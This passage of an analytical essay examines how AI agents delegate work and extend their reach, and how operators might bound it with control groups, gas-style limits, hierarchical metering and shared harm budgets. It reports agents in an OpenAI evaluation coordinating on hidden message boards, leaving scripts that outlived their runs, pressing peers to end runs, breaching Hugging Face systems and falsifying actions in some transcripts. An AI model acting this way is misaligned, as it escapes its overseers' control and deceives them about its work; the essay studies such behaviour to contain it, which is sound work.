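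Some agents also left scripts that would send information about the scoring to the board after their own runs had ended, and a few succeeded. The agents knew they wouldn't see the results. One described its script as altruistic because it would help its peers and not itself. The agent that first proposed the scripts removed its own shortly before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

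Other agents took larger risks for the group. Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to take part in experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. They also persuaded an agent with a very large budget to end its run early. The agents often gave up less than this suggests. The one with the large budget thought its chances were "maybe already near zero" because it had seen the secret code.

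The behaviour also returned after OpenAI had erased an earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, after a security alert on 27 June, staff found agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 6 July, after a separate outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software on which the agents had left their messages, which wiped the board. Agents launched from the following evening were communicating again within about 20 hours. The agent that started the new main board gave no sign of knowing about any other.

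Deleting the state carried over between runs had ended one set of projects but had not removed the tendency to start another. A firm that cleared its website agent's notes every night would have the same problem if the model, the task or the environment led each new run towards the same behaviour.

### Persistence, habit or a satisficer's reason

Persistence at the task explains what most of the agents in July were trying to do. Each had a test to pass, though many of the tests couldn't be passed honestly, and nearly all the agents in the sample were trying to get something that might help them pass. An agent trying only to raise its own score could have behaved in much the same way. The model that posted to GitHub was also finishing a task.

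Persistence is a poorer explanation for scripts that could help only other agents. A learned habit seems more likely. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced the breach to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model and its training included tasks that should have been impossible. METR adds that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have led them to treat requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI's list of causes, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, includes persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and "agents adopting goals from one another".

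Habit is also consistent with the accounting results, in which the models differed widely in how often they delegated and those that delegated most gained little. But the investigators' remit did not include how the July behaviour arose in training, so the evidence for a link to training comes mainly from OpenAI's account. Habit and persistence can also both contribute to the same behaviour, because training can make a model persistent, and a persistent model can pick up the habit of asking for help.

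These events weaken the case that short episodes keep agents' aims short-term, because some agents gave up time or took risks for results that would come after their own runs. They don't refute it, because helping a peer could have earned credit if training rewarded groups of agents for a shared result. The incentivized episode would then have been longer than one agent's run. Nobody has published enough about the training to show whether it rewarded groups this way.

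The satisficer argument would instead explain why an agent with a modest target might build a helper that optimizes hard. In July the agents believed they were failing, so they had a reason to look for any route to a pass, but they mostly recruited agents like themselves and didn't build stronger ones. The agent that removed its script had weighed a risk to its score against a small chance of improving it, which is closer to maximizing the chance of a pass than to accepting any plan above a threshold. The argument better fits OpenAI's model, which gave its second coding agent more freedom than it needed. A satisficer has no reason to choose the more restricted of two adequate helpers, though a careless choice of settings would look the same.

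### What none of the agents built

To show an agent deliberately building an unbounded optimizer, a case would need three features. The agent would have to create the helper or start it, the helper would have to keep improving some result with no stopping point, and the agent would have to choose it for that reason. None of these cases has all three:

- The subagents in the accounting test read files for one task and stopped with it.
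- The second coding agent in OpenAI's account was there to operate one tool.
- The scripts in *Agents of Chaos* had no stopping point, but they only watched a file.
- The July agents pursued an ambitious project, but its purpose was to pass a test, and they were working with runs that OpenAI had started.

The July project also depended on those runs continuing. Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The attack should have held up better if the coordinators had built something that could carry on without them.

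Still, the investigators' evidence ends on 13 July, and they didn't examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also weren't asked whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finding no such helpers in six days of activity is weak evidence about what more capable agents might build.

There is also evidence against a general drive to expand. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped exploring early, with time and money left. How far an agent extends its reach seems to depend heavily on the model and on whether it treats the task as finished.

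### A test with the permission varied

The accounting benchmark is close to the experiment needed to separate these explanations, because the same models did the same tasks with and without a way to start subagents. But it didn't vary what the models were allowed to do, and its scaffold stopped them from leaving anything behind.

A fuller test would cap each run of the website agent at 50 steps and give it a repair that takes 40 steps, one that takes 60 or one that is impossible. Half of the runs would include a tool for starting subagents. The instructions would allow helpers, forbid them or not mention them, for a total of 18 combinations. The runs without the tool would show whether an agent writes a program or contacts another agent instead.

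The researchers would count all the work in the spawn tree, then leave the sealed test environment running for a day to see what continued. They would have to take these measurements from outside the agents' reach, because an agent's own record might not be enough. In small trials in July, about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

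| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Persistence | Little extra work on the 40-step repair, and much more on the other two |
| Learned habit | Similar delegation on all three repairs, with large differences between models |
| A satisficer's reason | Helpers or programs whenever they are an easy way to reach the target, with no effort to limit what they do afterwards |

Testing a model with instructions that forbid helpers would show whether it delegates only when it is free to or also when told not to. If it delegated in 89% of runs when the instructions didn't mention helpers but in none when they forbade them, its operator could control the behaviour with a one-sentence instruction. If it still used helpers on the impossible repair, the operator would need a limit that the agent couldn't override.

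A test of whether agents extend their own reach without being asked would need many runs, because the most serious behaviour may be rare. If an agent leaves an unauthorized program running once in 100 runs, researchers need about 300 runs of the same setup for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000. Some runs should also take place side by side, because an agent tested alone could not join a project that another agent had started.

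## Whether all the work can be counted

Running that test or enforcing a whole-tree budget would require measuring everything an agent sets going. Tokens are fairly easy to count because every model call passes through the scaffold, but the website agent's monitoring script uses no tokens. A budget that covered the script would have to count something else that a program can use or do, such as processor time, payments or deletions.

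### Limiting a program and everything it starts

Operating systems can already limit a program together with any programs it starts. On Linux, a process is a running program, and a control group is a set of processes that share limits on resources such as memory and processor time. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group, and that a new process joins the group of the process that started it. Groups can contain smaller groups. A limit on the outer group covers everything inside it, and settings on the inner groups can't override it. Someone who controls only an inner group can subdivide it but can't move a process out of it.

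*AgentCgroup* (2026) describes how each tool call by a coding agent starts new processes. One control group can therefore cover all the agent's commands and whatever they launch. A single instruction freezes or kills the whole group, including processes that are just starting. That would have stopped the AI Scientist's self-relaunching script without anyone having to find each copy. Linux also reports whether a group still has live processes, so the firm could check each morning whether its agent had left something running.

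Deciding what to count for the monitoring script is harder. Control groups mostly limit what a group of processes uses at one time, not its total over a year. Linux records total processor time, but if each check takes a hundredth of a second, a year of 105,000 checks adds up to about 18 minutes. A limit on total processor time would therefore hardly restrict the script.

Some programs also start outside the group. If the agent schedules a job to run overnight, the operating system's scheduler starts the process, so it joins the scheduler's group. The firm can close this gap by putting the agent and its scheduler inside one outer group, provided the agent has no administrator rights over the machine that enforces the limit.

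### Nested calls on Ethereum

Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run small programs called contracts, limits the total work in a run. Every operation uses units called gas, and whoever starts the run sets and pays for a maximum amount. When one contract calls another, the gas for the call comes out of the caller's remaining gas, so splitting the work among many contracts doesn't raise the limit.

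*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) lets a caller pass on all but one 64th of its remaining gas. A contract with 64,000 units can give the next one at most 63,000, and that one can pass on at most 62,016. This limits nesting to about 340 levels in practice, which made a separate depth cap of about 1,024 unnecessary. A contract with an endless loop stops when its gas runs out, so nobody has to solve the halting problem. Contracts stay on the network after a run but run again only when someone pays for another run, whereas the monitoring script continues without using any more of anyone's gas or token allowance.

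Gas totals add up correctly, but some operations have been priced too low. Buterin proposed the rule after attackers had slowed the network with cheap operations that forced it to read a lot of data from disk. The same proposal raised the price of checking the size of another contract's code from 20 units of gas to 700. Ethereum Foundation (2026) describes another round of increases, prompted by considerable growth in the stored data since the last adjustment in 2021. Engineers can measure how long a disk read takes, but it is much harder to measure how much work many of an agent's actions involve.

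### Metering an agent's other resources

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies hierarchical accounting to agents. Agent libOS is software that handles an agent's requests to use models, tools, files and outside services. It counts model and tool calls, tokens, bytes read from and written to files, and traffic with remote services. For programs the agent starts, it also counts running time, processor time and peak memory.

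Agent libOS charges each use to the process responsible and to every process above it. Suppose the website agent's log reader has started a subagent to search the archive, and the subagent needs to write a file of up to 20 megabytes. Agent libOS can reserve 20 megabytes each from the allowances of the subagent, the log reader and the first agent. If the file turns out to be 14 megabytes, Agent libOS charges 14 to each of them and releases the other six. If it can confirm that the write never started, it releases all 20. If the machine crashes partway and no better measurement exists, it charges the full 20.

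In Agent libOS, starting a new branch from a saved state doesn't refill a process's budget, because the system reserves the saved budget against the current parent.

Agent libOS's counts can still differ from what the provider bills, because the software records a model call as a single call even if it takes several attempts to reach the provider. In 12 test runs with a real model, it counted 189 calls but made 195 attempts. Zhang's main scripted tests covered permissions rather than the accuracy of these counts. Agent libOS allowed no unauthorized effects among the 119 recorded, while a basic check wrapped around each tool allowed 20 out of 29. These results are encouraging about control, but they don't show how completely the software counts resource use.

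Zhang acknowledges that the software can't observe the effects of code that bypasses it. For example, an authorized command can start an ordinary program that uses the machine directly. A control group would still contain that program's processes, so using both methods would leave fewer gaps on the firm's own machines. But Agent libOS supervises one process tree per task, and neither method can count what happens after a request is sent to someone else's computer.

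### A payment with no reply

The accounts can be wrong about what happened even when every request goes through them. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* gives an example in which a user authorizes two payments and a coordinator gives one unit each to workers A and B.

| Event | Units left in the accounts | Payments made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each worker receives one unit | 2 | 0 |
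| B makes a payment | 1 | 1 |
| A requests a payment, and the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 |
| The controller stops waiting and refunds A's unit | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refunded unit | 0 | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

The allocation obeyed the conservation rule, but the refund relied on the assumption that a request with no reply had failed. When the controller stopped waiting, it couldn't distinguish a failed request from a slow payment. A longer wait would make the mistake rarer, but no wait is long enough to rule it out. Giving each payment an identification number so that the receiver ignores repeats wouldn't help either, because B's second payment is a new one with its own number.

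The remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged. Before sending the request, the worker's accounts set aside the most that it could cost. That amount stays unavailable until the receiver confirms the payment or proves that it never accepted the request and never will. If neither happens, the system can write off the unit permanently but can't return it. At any moment, every unit issued must be in exactly one of six places:

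available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

In the example, B would never have received the refund, and the user would have made two payments. If A's request had really failed and nobody could prove it, the user would have made only one. The rule protects the limit but prevents some authorized work. That seems sensible for payments but could be irritating for routine requests that often time out.

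The guarantee also assumes that every payment passes through one gateway, a checkpoint that compares each request with the accounts before carrying it out. If the website agent has the firm's card number and can pay a supplier directly, the accounts will balance but omit that payment. What the system can guarantee also depends on the receiver. If the receiver rejects repeated requests and lets the system look up past ones, the guarantee can cover both the accounts and the actual payments. If the receiver provides receipts but may process repeats, the system can avoid unsafe refunds but may have to write off more units. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the accounts can be consistent but won't be reliable evidence of what the agent spent.

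Tests supported the design. They simulated lost, late and repeated messages and crashed two processes that shared the work, but they did not involve a real payment company, whose systems might not provide the evidence the design needs.

### Cheap actions with large effects

Counting all of an agent's work would still leave out much of what people worry about. The website agent might use 50,000 tokens and ten minutes to read a month of logs, then 50 tokens and less than a second to delete the firm's order records. Reading the logs changes nothing, but the deletion could put the firm out of business if there is no backup. An action's consequences depend on what it changes and whether anyone can undo it, and tokens and seconds measure neither.

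Wang proposes a budget measured in the probability of harm. The operator defines the harm to prevent, such as losing customers' records, and chooses the largest acceptable probability δ that it happens at any point in the task. Subagents in a sandbox, where outside controls make that harm impossible, use none of the budget. When a subagent asks for an action that could cause the harm, a separate program called a governor sets how much of the shared budget the action will use and deducts that amount before permitting it. If too little remains, the governor blocks the action.

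Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th permitted action causes the harm, and aᵢ its charge. The method requires that

P(Hᵢ | everything known before the action) ≤ aᵢ

and that all the charges add up to no more than δ. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any harm is at most δ. This holds whatever the shape of the tree, and even if one shared fault could make many agents fail together.

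For example, if the firm accepts a 1% chance of losing its order records this year, and each change to the live database counts as a 0.1% risk, the agent can make ten changes. After that it has to stop or ask the firm for a higher limit. A retry counts as another 0.1%, because the previous attempt may already have had an effect.

A shared budget reduces risk most when authority spreads quickly. Wang calculated the risk without one, assuming each agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing the harm. If each agent passes authority to 0.6 others on average, the chance of harm somewhere in the tree is 1.23%. At an average of one it is 9.68%, and at 1.4 it is 51.86%. If the charges are valid, a shared budget would keep the risk within δ in all three cases by blocking further actions.

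Charging for actions also lets an agent explore more than charging for every subagent. In a simulation of 200,000 tasks, an agent generated several candidate solutions, scored them imperfectly and acted on the best. The risk budget was 5% and each charge was 1%, so charging for every candidate allowed at most five. Charging only for the chosen one removed that limit, and 14 candidates worked best. The average value of the result, after deducting compute, rose from 0.697 to 0.737, an increase of nearly 6%. The simulation shows that the accounting rule can matter, but not how large the benefit would be in real work.

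The weak point is the charges, which can be right on average but too low for the requests the agent sends. Suppose half of all proposed database changes are safe, the other half each have a 0.2% chance of causing the harm, and a monitor rates every change at 0.1%. If the agent handles the safe changes in the sandbox and sends only the risky ones to the governor, each request has twice the risk the governor charges for. Ten requests would use up the 1% the firm accepted, but their total risk could be about 2%. The charge therefore has to account for why the agent chose that request, and Wang doesn't provide a method for doing this.

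*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) charges for expected damage in a similar way, based on the value that would still be at risk after everything reversible had been undone. One account covers all the agents working for the same person or firm, even on unrelated tasks. Suppose a firm can afford to lose \$1,000 and has 40 agents, each allowed to pay up to \$500. If the same forged invoice reaches all 40, they could pay out \$20,000 without any agent exceeding its own limit. In Mohammadi's controlled study, checks on single actions let groups of agents exceed the overall limit by up to 48 times, while the shared account kept every correctly charged run within it.

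The limit depends on charging each action correctly, and Mohammadi considers setting those charges the central unsolved problem, because actions vary widely, their risks are connected, and an agent may describe its own action misleadingly. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 at deployment rather than relying on the agent's description. A subagent inherits the total its parent has already used, so delegating can't reset the count. But inheritance limits each line of delegation separately, so two subagents of the same parent can exceed the limit together unless they also share a balance. If the parent has used 0.3 of an allowed 0.8, each subagent could use another 0.5, taking the combined total to 1.3.

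Rough weights may still be better than none. A firm could probably agree that deleting customer records should count far more toward the limit than restarting a server, even if it couldn't justify the exact figures. But it shouldn't present the total as a measured probability of disaster.

### What remains outside

Even a well-calibrated budget on the firm's own systems would miss some work. The easiest to count is work that later runs build on under a fresh budget, because a single annual allowance would cover every run. The firm could also use records of where data came from, which Agent libOS already keeps, to identify new runs that continue an old project. But every run reads the website, so these records would soon link nearly everything the firm does into one enormous tree. A yearly limit on the account is simpler, though it can't distinguish one long project from many small ones.

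Work that agents do on other people's machines and accounts is harder to count. If the firm rents a server from a cloud company, it can count the usage the company reports against the budget. If the agent uses a machine without permission, the owner bears the cost and the firm may never receive a record. For instance, a token budget at OpenAI would not have counted any processor time that OpenAI's agents used on Hugging Face's computers in July. Better accounting could cover outside services that agree to report usage. For other outside machines and services, the firm can only count or block the requests that leave its own systems.

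An agent can also leave a program with a third party, perhaps by setting up checks on an outside monitoring service. The program might keep running long after the firm has closed the agent's budget. The firm could still account for that work when the agent hands the program over, if the permission has an end date. Wang requires the charge for a lasting permission to cover every use and later effect until it expires. A 30-day subscription with a fixed number of checks has a maximum charge that the firm can reserve in advance, but a subscription with no end date may have no maximum. If strangers copy the program and run it themselves, the firm can't realistically count those copies.

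Work is hardest to count when the agent persuades people to do it. Suppose the agent emails an employee asking them to restart the server every Monday. The firm can count the email, and could count messages that ask for something risky more heavily. But it can't tell in advance how much work the request will cause, and the employee may have good reasons for agreeing or refusing. Counting every restart as the agent's would misstate who decided to do it. The firm might find the restarts in its server's logs, but if the agent had persuaded a customer to do something at home, there would be no log to check.
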